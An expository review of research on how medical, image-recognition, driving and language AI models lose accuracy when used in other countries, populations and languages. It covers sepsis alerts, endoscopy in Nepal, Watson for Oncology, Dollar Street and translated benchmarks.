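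The researchers therefore also checked whether each hourly score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one. When Wong and colleagues judged predictions one at a time, they found a smaller drop in AUROC, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning may account for some of the difference, but the two studies also had different patients and calculated the AUROC differently.

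Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this and calculate that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the total. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often have an early false alarm, which can silence the alert they need a few hours later.

The two findings are compatible, and which matters more depends on what staff do after an alert. Silencing later alerts could be dangerous if a nurse checks the patient once and moves on, but later alerts matter less if the first one puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay. When alerts are judged over the whole stay, staff at the four systems would have to deal with four to eight alerts for each case of sepsis, which is much more manageable than 24 false alarms. Neither study measured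 whether the alerts saved lives.

### European endoscopy models in Nepal

Moving a model to another country can change the equipment, the patients and the labels at once. Oli, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, collected 1,300 images at Dhulikhel Hospital in Nepal from endoscopies, in which a doctor examines the gut with a small camera. They then trained two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on each of two European datasets. HyperKvasir comes from Norway, and GastroVision from Norway and Sweden.

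The table shows F1 scores, calculated as 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV). A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training data | Classifier | F1 on the European test images | F1 on the Nepali images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperKvasir | ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| HyperKvasir | DenseNet-121 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| GastroVision | ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| GastroVision | DenseNet-121 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

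The classifiers trained on HyperKvasir lost 0.75 and 0.67, and those trained on GastroVision lost 0.45 and 0.32. The GastroVision classifiers lost less mainly because they did worse on the European images to begin with.

Oli and colleagues attribute the losses to the change of population, noting that endoscopes, bowel preparation, image colours and the mix of diseases vary between regions. But the labels changed too. HyperKvasir has 23 classes, GastroVision has 27 and SAGE has 18, so the researchers translated the European classes into SAGE's with specialists' help and removed images whose class had no equivalent in SAGE. If SAGE also has classes with no European equivalent, a classifier trained on the European data could never label images in those classes correctly.

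The labels also differ in form. The European classifiers choose one class for each image, while an image in SAGE can have several labels, such as the part of the gut, a polyp and an instrument. On an image with those three labels, a classifier that could give only one, and gave it correctly, would have a PPV of 100% but a sensitivity of 33%, for an F1 of 0.5. How much this lowered the reported scores depends on how the researchers handled such images, which the paper doesn't describe outside its published code.

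The Nepali labels are also open to dispute. When three medical experts independently labelled 100 of the images, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.76 for the number of polyps but only 0.62 for abnormalities and 0.51 for landmarks in the gut. Even an excellent classifier would score lower on images that experts label differently.

The Nepali images may also be harder to classify. The hospital couldn't store video, so the dataset contains only images that a doctor chose to save, and specialists then favoured those showing disease or a clear landmark. Even two classifiers trained on SAGE itself did badly, with mean average precision scores of 0.18 and 0.30. This measure averages the PPV over many thresholds and all the labels, and a perfect score is 1. It isn't directly comparable with F1, but the low scores suggest that the change of country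 isn't the whole problem.

Training the classifiers on HyperKvasir and then on SAGE raised both scores to 0.40. The Norwegian images therefore helped in Nepal once the classifiers had also trained on Nepali examples.

So the study shows that these European classifiers were not usable in Nepal without changes, but not that differences between patients caused most of the drop in performance. The Nepali experts could test this by relabeling some of the Norwegian images with SAGE's 18 labels. If the classifiers also did badly on those, the cause would be the labels, because the classifiers were trained on similar images.

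### A maternal risk model in Nigeria

Nearly all of the measured performance disappeared in *SAGE*, but a maternal health model tested in Nigeria kept most of its ability to rank patients by risk. Yesil (2026) nevertheless reported the study under the headline *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*. The researchers, who published in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*, trained the model on Asian datasets to estimate a pregnant woman's risk from her age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature. They then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

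The AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.865, a large drop, though 0.865 is still better than Michigan's result with version 2 of the sepsis model. At thresholds that gave 80% specificity, sensitivity fell from 96% to 75%.

Calibration worsened more. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies across groups of patients with similar predictions, rose from 0.045 to 0.234. Predicted risks were therefore off by about 23 percentage points on average. The model might still help a clinic decide whom to see first, but a clinic that referred every woman with a predicted risk above 30% could refer far too many women or far too few.

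The average also did not show how poorly the model performed among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. For them, the AUROC was 0.58, and the model wrongly flagged two-thirds of those who were not at high risk. The group was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.43 to 0.73, so the model could have been useless or fairly good for these women.

Models trained on data from two online collections, Kaggle and UCI, had an AUROC of 0.92 in Nigeria, compared with 0.82 for models trained on data from a third, Mendeley. This difference makes it misleading to treat "Asian data" as if it all came from one setting. A simple logistic regression held up better than the more complex model.

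Public datasets like these can also contain duplicate records. If the same reading is in both the training data and the test set, the model can score well at home by memorising it, and its performance will then seem to drop sharply abroad. The researchers removed 1,987 duplicates. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* reports 562 repeated readings in a dataset of 1,014 patient records.

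### Watson for Oncology and its agreement with doctors

Researchers can check a sepsis model against what later happened to the patient, but it is harder to say whether a recommended cancer treatment was correct. They usually evaluated Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, by measuring how often it agreed with local doctors. *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* (Salazar-Garcés, Morales-Urrutia et al., 2026) collects these results for breast cancer. The main Watson studies date from 2017 to 2020.

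Agreement was usually higher for cancer that had not spread. In an Indian study of 638 patients, Watson's recommendations matched those of a hospital's panel of specialists in 80% of cases where the cancer had not spread, but only 45% where it had. One Chinese study found 77% agreement on treatment after surgery and 27.5% for cancer that had spread. Another Chinese study, with only 132 patients, found a much smaller gap (79% and 70%).

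How often a system agreed with doctors also depended on which doctors it was compared with. In a study of 4,703 patients in China, India and Thailand, Watson agreed with teams of specialists in 88% of cases but with individual clinicians in only 62%. A Chinese study of another advisory system found 68% agreement with junior specialists and 49% with senior ones.

Even the figures for one hospital can be hard to interpret. Salazar-Garcés and colleagues list three publications on what appears to be the same group of 638 Indian patients, with overall agreement of 73%, about 90% and 93%. The publication with the 90% figure also gives 80% for cancer that had not spread and 45% for cancer that had. An overall figure can't be higher than both of its parts, so the 90% must come from a different comparison or be a mistake.

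Agreement between Watson and doctors is a proxy for good treatment, and disagreement doesn't show who was right. If Watson recommends a drug that a hospital can't obtain or its patients can't afford, a doctor who chooses something else may be making the better decision. But Watson's recommendation may be better if it is a newer treatment that local doctors have not yet adopted. High agreement could also mean that both made the same mistake. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know why the doctors disagreed and what happened to the patients.

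A system built for local practice may not agree with doctors much more often than an imported one. CSCO AI, a Chinese system, matched specialist teams in 80% of 537 cases, slightly more often than Watson did in the Chinese studies. Navya, another treatment system, agreed with an academic panel in 97% of 530 cases from 68 countries. This is the most impressive result of its kind in the review, but Salazar-Garcés and colleagues judged the study, like the Indian studies of Watson, to be at high risk of bias from funding or conflicts of interest.

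### Models that kept their accuracy

Some models do almost as well in new hospitals as in the ones that supplied their training data. Patel and colleagues also reviewed Epic's other models, and the results varied widely.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC at other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Deterioration on a hospital ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
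| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

The result for deaths in intensive care comes from a single study, but it had nearly 64,000 patients. The deterioration model, which predicts death or an emergency move to intensive care, has been tested more broadly, on about 543,000 patients at 15 sites, but its AUROC at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

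The label may explain part of this pattern. Hospitals everywhere record deaths in the same way but define sepsis differently. Missed appointments probably depend on local conditions such as public transport and working hours. But the label can't explain the whole pattern, because the end-of-life model also lost a lot of accuracy. Two of its three tests covered only people with cancer, who are harder to rank because they resemble one another. In the other test, on about 216,000 older adults, the AUROC was 0.82.

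Some models have also kept their accuracy in another country. The model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital had an AUROC of 0.69 at a Swiss hospital, close to the American average, even though only 5% of the Swiss patients returned, compared with 10% to 12% at three American hospitals. A model from the review by Salazar-Garcés and colleagues, which predicts how breast cancers respond to a type of drug, had an AUROC of 0.996 on an American database and 0.980 on 343 patients in China, a very small drop that the review calls a decline. More hospitals would need to test the model before anyone could rely on figures this high.

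### Which patients benefit?

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) reviewed 171 studies, published up to January 2024, of medical AI that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. In places like the one where developers had built the model, AI was right in 82.9% of cases and human practitioners in 77.3%. In a different city or country, AI was right in 74.1% and humans in 76.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

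On average, the AI was therefore no longer more accurate than the people it was compared with, but it was still about as accurate. A clinic with no radiologist might gain more from a program that is as good as an average radiologist than a large hospital would from one slightly better than its own staff.

The two pairs of figures come from different studies of different models, so they don't show that a typical model loses nine percentage points in a new setting. Chen and colleagues also warn that matching local practitioners may not be good enough, because practitioners may be less accurate in hospitals with few specialists, heavy workloads and poor equipment.

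The evidence is weakest for the countries that might gain most from medical AI. No study came from a low-income country, and only about 5% of patient groups came from lower-middle-income countries. In the lower-middle-income countries, AI was right in 76.7% of cases and humans in 82.2%. Chen and colleagues describe AI as performing comparably to humans there because the difference was not statistically significant. But with so few studies, a real disadvantage of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

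## How do image recognition and driving datasets fare in other countries?

Soap, cars and weddings look different from place to place, and some image labels name an object that many households don't own. Even so, naming the object in a photograph seems to depend less on local judgement than diagnosing sepsis does, because most people agree on what a toothbrush is.

### Bridegrooms and bars of soap

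In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and Open Images. They could trace about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images to a country. Of these, about 32% came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. China supplied 1% and India 2%.

The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find online photographs that matched certain labels and showed a community they belonged to. A model trained on ImageNet often labelled the Indian bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour. A model trained on Open Images gave American and Australian bridegrooms consistently high scores for "bridegroom", but its scores for Ethiopian and Pakistani bridegrooms varied widely. The paper plots these scores but doesn't report how often the models were wrong.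 It may also understate the problem, because the search tools used to find the photographs relied partly on image classifiers and would tend to miss the hardest examples.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) measured the accuracy of six systems, including services sold by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. Dollar Street also records each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. They counted an answer as correct if a human rater thought any of the system's top five labels matched.

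Image recognition was about 10% less accurate for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points less accurate in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems tested labelled a photograph of soap in a Nepali home as food, but they tended to suggest sinks, taps and toiletries for soap in a British home.

DeVries and colleagues blame both the geography of the training data and the language used to collect it. Developers usually build image collections by searching the web for English words. When the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for English words and their Hindi translations, the results looked clearly different.

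### How large is the gap now?

Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *African or European Swallow?*, ran a more recent test with GeoDE, a set of photographs of 40 kinds of everyday object from six world regions. For each photograph, 12 models that accept both images and text had to choose between four labels. Accuracy on the African photographs was about 2 to 4 percentage points below each model's overall average. The most accurate model scored 91.5% on European photographs and 87.6% on African ones.

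These results don't show that the gap has shrunk since 2019. Choosing from four labels is easier than naming an object unaided, and GeoDE compares regions rather than incomes. The models were also small, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

General improvements in image models don't seem to close the income gap. *STAMP* (2026) compared models on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs and found that the better ones were more accurate for both richer and poorer homes, but improved more on the richer ones. The sample covers incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, so it leaves out the very poor homes in the 2019 comparison. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) analysed the captions in three large, newer training datasets and found that they still cover some regions substantially better than others.

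### Is the problem the object, the background or the label?

The Nepali soap is a case of covariate shift. It is still soap, and a model could learn to recognise it from more photographs of similar soap. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) had raters compare about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with typical pictures of the same objects and record how they differed. According to the summary in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tokas and colleagues, 2024), unusual textures and partly hidden objects contributed to the errors in poorer regions.

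An unexpected background can also mislead a model, such as when a toothbrush is outside a bathroom. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *World in a Frame* with ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used AI to generate pictures of a dish on a plain background, then added other dishes, or a street or landmark from various continents. The models had to name the original dish and the country it is most associated with. The additions lowered accuracy by 1 to 14 points for the country and 1 to 8 points for the dish, and backgrounds lowered it more than other dishes did.

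The lower figure is the better evidence of a fault, because a street scene shouldn't change the name of a dish, though it is normally a reasonable clue to where the meal comes from. The effect could be larger or smaller in real photographs.

In other cases the label is the problem. DeVries and colleagues noticed that some Dollar Street labels describe what an object is for. In a poorer home, "refrigerator" may refer to pots and pans used for cooling things. A system that correctly answers "pot" is then marked wrong. Some of the measured accuracy gap between income levels may therefore come from how the labels are defined, and more photographs of electric refrigerators in Burkina Faso would not reduce that part.

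### Labelling objects by what they are for

When people sleep, cook and clean with different things, one solution is to label objects by the activity they are used for. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reorganises part of Dollar Street this way, so a Western bed, a Nepali charpai (a woven bed) and a Malawian straw mat all come under "sleeping". The atlas covers 46 functions and 288 objects, and the researchers cite at least one published source, usually an ethnography, for each pairing of object and function.

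On average, 38% of the photographs under a Dollar Street label showed an object that did not match the label, according to an AI model. Other AI models wrote a description of the function behind each of 270 labels and named the objects in the photographs, and researchers corrected 1,458 of those names by hand. When 21 people in seven countries checked a sample, they said the description fitted the photograph 90% of the time.

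The researchers then tested the descriptions on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. If 100 photographs had the label "bed", for example, they would rank the whole collection by how well each photograph matched "bed" and count how many of the top 100 had that label. They would then do the same with "object that provides a place to sleep". Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the labelled photographs that the search finds.

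With function descriptions, the difference in recall between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 points with a newer model, SigLIP 2. But recall fell overall. Nwatu and colleagues plot the drop but don't state its size in the text. Some descriptions were too vague for CLIP, which retrieved pictures of crockery and cutlery for "an object that cleans dishes and utensils".

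A gap can narrow just because results for richer homes get worse, so the 6-point narrowing doesn't prove that poorer homes benefited. A version that combined the name and the function, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", is more promising because recall rose markedly for poorer homes and fell only slightly for richer ones.

An earlier paper, *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2024), shows how severe this trade-off can be. Adding the name of a poor country to a search, as in "cutlery from Cameroon", raised recall by 9.7 points for the poorest homes but lowered it by 22.5 points for the richest. Translating the search into a main local language lowered recall for poorer homes in 35 of 39 countries.

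Better descriptions also can't supply categories that a dataset lacks. Of the 100 rarest objects in the atlas, 34, including the charpai and the clay stove, had no label in any of seven widely used datasets. This is only a rough sign of neglect, because the 34 also include laundry pods and bladeless fans, and a dataset with the label "stove" still counted as lacking "clay stove".

### German-trained car detectors on American roads

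Cars vary less than beds, but they too differ between countries. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, studied detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. The German training data, KITTI, came from the Karlsruhe area. Waymo, a self-driving car company, recorded much of the American data in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View.

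According to the paper's introduction, a detector trained on KITTI did 36% worse on Waymo's data than one trained on Waymo's data, and later papers repeat that figure. The main results include much larger drops. For nearby cars in full view, average precision, which summarizes the share of detections that are correct across thresholds, fell from 85.3 to 11.9 out of 100.

The detectors could usually find the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was above 0.7, where overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. The average car in KITTI, the German dataset, is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high, compared with 4.80, 2.11 and 1.79 in Waymo's data. A box of KITTI's average size, placed perfectly inside an average Waymo car, would have an overlap of 9.6 / 18.1 = 0.53 and count as a miss. When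 the researchers gave each detected car its true size without changing its position, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1.

Lidar measures only the sides of a car that face it, so a detector trained in Germany has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data. Cars in America are longer, so the same view of a rear bumper corresponds to a longer car there. This is concept shift caused by a real difference in car size, and more German data would not correct it.

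To correct for the difference in car size between the countries, Wang and colleagues resized the cars in the German training scenes by the average difference. They changed both the boxes and the lidar points inside them, then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. The table compares this method with other approaches.

| Approach | Average precision on nearby Waymo cars |
|---|---|
| German training only | 11.9 |
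| Adding the average size difference to each predicted box | 16.2 |
| Resizing the German cars using national sales figures | 22.8 |
| Resizing them using the average size in Waymo's labels | 53.3 |
| Further training on 10 labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| Training on Waymo's data | 85.3 |

Adjusting the predicted boxes did little because the detector already predicted somewhat larger boxes for larger cars, so the adjustment often overcorrected. Resizing the training scenes worked far better, but the best version used average car sizes from Waymo's labels, and a developer entering a new country might not have such labels. Averages from sales figures don't require labels, and on two of the other three datasets they worked about as well as averages from the labels.

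Using sales figures to adjust detectors for local car sizes worked much less well on Waymo's data, perhaps because the boxes there don't match the cars on sale. In the sales figures, American cars are on average 14 centimetres wider than German ones, but the boxes in the Waymo data are 49 centimetres wider than those in KITTI, the German dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cities where the data were collected and the age of KITTI explain some of the mismatch. Raters may also have drawn the boxes differently, for instance by including wing mirrors.

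The driving datasets differ in what they label a car. Waymo's raters labeled every kind of vehicle a car. The Ford F-Series, a pickup that was America's best-selling vehicle, is labeled a car in a second dataset and sometimes a truck in a third. A detector trained on one dataset could therefore lose accuracy on another, even within the United States.

### Minibuses and thin-wheeled motorcycles

Nair and colleagues took models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries, and tested them on 10,547 street scenes from six continents. The task was instance segmentation, which means outlining each object in a photograph and naming it.

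The models often labelled African minibuses as cars, and thin-wheeled motorcycles in Africa and Asia as bicycles. To separate errors in naming from errors in outlining, the researchers merged similar labels, so that "car" counted as a correct answer for a bus or a truck. They also merged motorcycles with bicycles, and riders with other people. The table shows the average overlap between the true outlines and those predicted by one model, Swin-L. An object with the wrong name scores zero.

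| Object | Europe | Africa | Europe, labels merged | Africa, labels merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Merging the labels almost eliminated the gap for buses, so the model outlined African buses about as well as European ones but misnamed them. Nair and colleagues conclude that naming errors are the main source of the geographic gap, but their results clearly support this only for buses. For this model's outlines, merging removed 90% of the variation between continents for buses, 47% for riders, 39% for motorcycles, 37% for trucks and 10% for bicycles. With an older model, Mask R-CNN, it removed only 29% for buses. The African figures are rough because they come from 154 photographs containing 80 buses.

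This is consistent with the finding that German-trained lidar detectors mostly got the boxes wrong. Wang and colleagues looked only at cars, and lidar can't capture a car's full length, whereas a photograph shows its outline. Nair and colleagues also found almost no geographic gap for cars.

One suggestion is to use broader labels, such as "four-wheeler", when a European model must be used elsewhere without retraining. This avoids naming errors but loses information that may matter on the road, since passengers may step out of a stopped minibus and a motorcycle can go much faster than a bicycle.

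Training on African street scenes would keep the distinctions, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a bus. Nair and colleagues point out that European raters might label a similar vehicle a car, in which case the model is applying its source labels correctly. A developer can measure the average length of American cars and correct for it, but can't settle by measurement whether a minibus is a bus or a straw mat is a bed. That depends on what the label is for, and may require a new category.

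## Do large general-purpose models remove the problem?

The German car detectors learned from one region's roads, and hospital A's triage model learned from one hospital's patients. A large general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, learns from text and pictures collected across the internet. It might fail less often in a new country for three reasons. Its training data covers many places, so fewer cases should be unfamiliar. It can follow written instructions, so nobody has to label training examples for each task. And users can tell it which country they are in, so it could apply local standards.

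Wider training data should help with covariate shift, and naming the country should help with concept shift. Training without labels saves money, but developers still need labelled examples to test whether the model works.

### Does more data cover more of the world?

The internet covers some places far better than others. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while the main languages of poorer countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

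A developer could respond by collecting so much data that even rare material becomes plentiful. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, using models that match images to text. They trained the models on collections of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-caption pairs from the web. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, repeating the smaller collections, so the comparison measures the effect of more varied data rather than more computing. The table shows error rates for the largest model.

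| Task | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ImageNet | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the right caption for a photograph (COCO, a standard test) | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Naming household objects in Dollar Street | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Naming everyday objects in GeoDE | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Working out where a Dollar Street photograph comes from | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Working out which country a GeoDE photograph comes from | 50.2% | 47.6% |

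The extra data made no significant difference on the usual Western tests, but it significantly improved results on the tests of cultural diversity taken together. Much of that gain was in identifying where a photograph was taken. The models improved much less at naming what was in it, and the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes in Dollar Street barely changed. The benefit for languages was clearer, because accuracy rose more in languages that are rare online than in common ones.

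Before training, developers usually filter out pairs in which the text doesn't seem to match the picture, often using CLIP to score the match. Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English pairs chosen by CLIP with the same number chosen without a quality filter. CLIP's selection gave better results on the Western tests but worse results on the tests of cultural diversity. A second filter, which they trained on their own web data, also did worse on cultural diversity. One likely reason is that a filter gives low scores to pictures of objects it doesn't recognise, so it may throw out a correctly captioned picture of a charpai.

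Using the rare material more often in training also helps. Seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, together made up only 0.8% of the pairs. When the researchers raised each of them to 1% of the training mix, accuracy in those languages improved considerably, while accuracy in the common languages fell slightly.

These models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may make better use of rare examples. But people writing captions in different countries may call the same minibus a bus or a car, and a model can't learn which country's usage applies from more of these captions.

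### Does it help to name the country?

In *Does Country Matter?* (2026), Munira and Kabir tested what happens when only the stated country changes. They used the records of 284 adults in Bangladesh, 112 of whom had early chronic kidney disease according to blood and urine tests. They gave two language models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, nine facts about each person, such as age group, diabetes and anaemia, and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Both models were right about 156 people (65 with the disease and 91 without). The researchers then asked about those 156 again, replacing Bangladesh with each of 25 other countries.

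| Country given to Qwen3 | Cases detected, out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh, China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Spain, Canada, United States | 65 |
| Australia, Fiji, Finland, France, Italy, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Switzerland, United Kingdom | 57–59 |
| Bhutan, Maldives, Mauritius, New Zealand, Tonga, United Arab Emirates | 53–55 |
| Afghanistan | 51 |
| Iceland, Norway | 50 |

Mistral's results varied less by country. It missed two cases when the country was Iceland and none for any other country, but it wrongly flagged 20 of the 91 healthy people when the country was the United Arab Emirates.

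A model might reasonably flag a few less borderline patients in countries where a disease is rarer, but Qwen3's changes didn't follow prevalence. It detected fewer cases for Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives, where kidney disease is relatively common, than for Finland, Italy and France, where it is much rarer. The changes didn't follow geography either. Results for Afghanistan were close to those for Norway, and results for Pakistan matched those for Canada.

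Munira and Kabir kept only the people both models had classified correctly, so any change counted as an error. They could not have detected a country name correcting earlier mistakes, though such corrections were possible because at least one model was wrong about the other 128 people. Both models are also small and had to answer in a single token (a word or piece of a word), without working through the case. The strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently, but a hospital can't assume so without testing them.

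Larger models also change their judgments depending on the country named in the prompt. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro play people from ten national backgrounds and judge whether 500 answers about public issues expressed appropriate values. Every pair of personas disagreed on more than 10% of the answers, and the Arab and German personas disagreed on more than 30%. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of real cultural differences, but they didn't compare the personas with people from those countries, so Gemini may have been reproducing stereotypes. Naming Singapore in the prompt didn't bring GPT-4's judgments any closer to those of CREHate's Singaporean raters.

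### Translated tests

To test whether a model works in Yoruba or Bengali, developers need questions in that language, and the cheapest way to get them is to translate an English test. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, made up of 242 datasets. It counted each language in each dataset separately and found that 56% were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself, and the rest were partly adapted.

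Even a perfect translation can make a correct label wrong. If a question asks which number to call in an emergency and the label is 911, a model that answers the Hindi version with India's number, 112, is marked wrong for giving the more useful answer. More often the label stays correct but the question stops being relevant. Answering questions about American history correctly in Yoruba is weak evidence that a model would be useful in Nigeria.

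MMLU is a popular test made up of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, written in English, and developers often use translations of it. In *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), reviewers read 50 questions from each subject and judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions tied to a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, mostly that of the United States. The questions in one subject, "Moral Scenarios", are about judging behaviour by "moral standards in the US", and that standard remains in a faithful translation.

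It is less clear whether culturally dependent questions change which model looks best. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all the reviewed questions, then separately on the culturally dependent ones and on the rest. The ranking on the culturally dependent questions differed from the overall ranking about twice as much as the ranking on the rest did. But the rest made up 72% of the full set, so its ranking was bound to resemble the overall one, and the smaller culturally dependent set would produce more random movement.

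*MultiLoKo* (2025) offers a more direct comparison, using questions written locally. Hupkes and Bogoychev had native speakers of 31 languages write 500 questions per language from Wikipedia pages of local interest, then compared models' scores on these questions with their scores on questions translated from English. For some languages, a model's two scores differed by as much as 22 points. The average difference was close to zero because the translated questions were easier in some languages and harder in others. The 11 models ranked the same on both sets, but their average scores ranged from 3% to 34%, and differences that large are hard to reverse. A translated test may therefore be enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to decide whether either performs well enough in a language such as Bengali.

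Poor translation adds further error. Every model's average score was 2% to 34% lower on machine-translated questions than on human translations of the same questions. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic, recommends using material by native speakers instead of unchecked machine-translated tests.

Local exams are one source of such material, and *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes INCLUDE, a benchmark that uses them. But *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) argues that differences between leading models on INCLUDE reflect how many facts they can recall rather than how well they handle the language.

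*Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday knowledge. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote questions in 136 language varieties, and about 60% of the questions in the final test involve local food, customs or other culturally specific details. Some research groups tried drafting questions with language models, but most of the drafts were unusable. The two groups that reported figures kept 15% and 22% of their drafts.

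Some commercial models averaged over 90%, which is good evidence for the hopeful case, but results in some languages were very poor. In a second part of the test, the researchers translated 103 questions that avoid local customs into 131 language varieties. The best commercial model's accuracy differed by 68 percentage points between its best and worst languages, so it scored at most 32% in the worst one, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Since the questions were the same in every language and had little to do with culture, the model probably didn't know the language well enough. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

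Many languages have too few tests to show whether large general-purpose models remove the problem. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the 160 languages with the least data typically have tests for only one to three kinds of task, mainly translation and classification, compared with a median of 14 for the ten best-served languages. They describe safety testing in the less-served languages as "effectively nonexistent". Only eight of the 51 benchmarks report basic facts about their raters, such as where they come from.

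### Hate speech on Twitter

Content moderation combines these difficulties, because a platform has to apply one set of rules in many languages. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied how well Twitter (now X) did this. They sampled 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three native speakers labelled each tweet using Twitter's own hateful conduct policy, so the study measured whether Twitter enforced its rules, not whether the rules suited each country.

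Five months later, only 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, compared with 56% of scams and 50% of adult content. Users may have deleted some of those hateful tweets themselves. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets. After adjusting for other features of the tweets, the study found that hateful tweets were at most slightly more likely to disappear than the rest. Removal rates did not differ significantly between languages, but each language had only 32 to 181 hateful tweets, so the study could have missed sizeable differences.

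The researchers then tested whether software could have found the hateful tweets. The table shows the best conventional classifier for each language, which was always Google's Perspective API. A random classifier would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of tweets that are hateful, and a perfect one would have an average precision of 1. Rater agreement is measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

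| Language | Hateful tweets | Rater agreement | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Performance was poor in every language and worst outside the European ones. Neither disputed labels nor the rarity of hate can explain the Turkish result, because Turkish raters agreed with each other more than raters in any other language did, and hate was more common in the Turkish data than in most of the others. A shortage of data can't fully explain the poor performance, because results were worse in English than in French, Spanish and Portuguese.

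GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from late 2025, didn't solve the problem. Given a definition of hate speech and no examples, it found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. Low prevalence makes this hard to avoid, as it did for hospital B's triage flags. On average, 0.29% of tweets in the eight languages are hateful, so if a model caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged just 1% of the others, only 19% of its flags would be correct. With the same error rates on a benchmark in which half the posts were hateful, about 99% would be correct.

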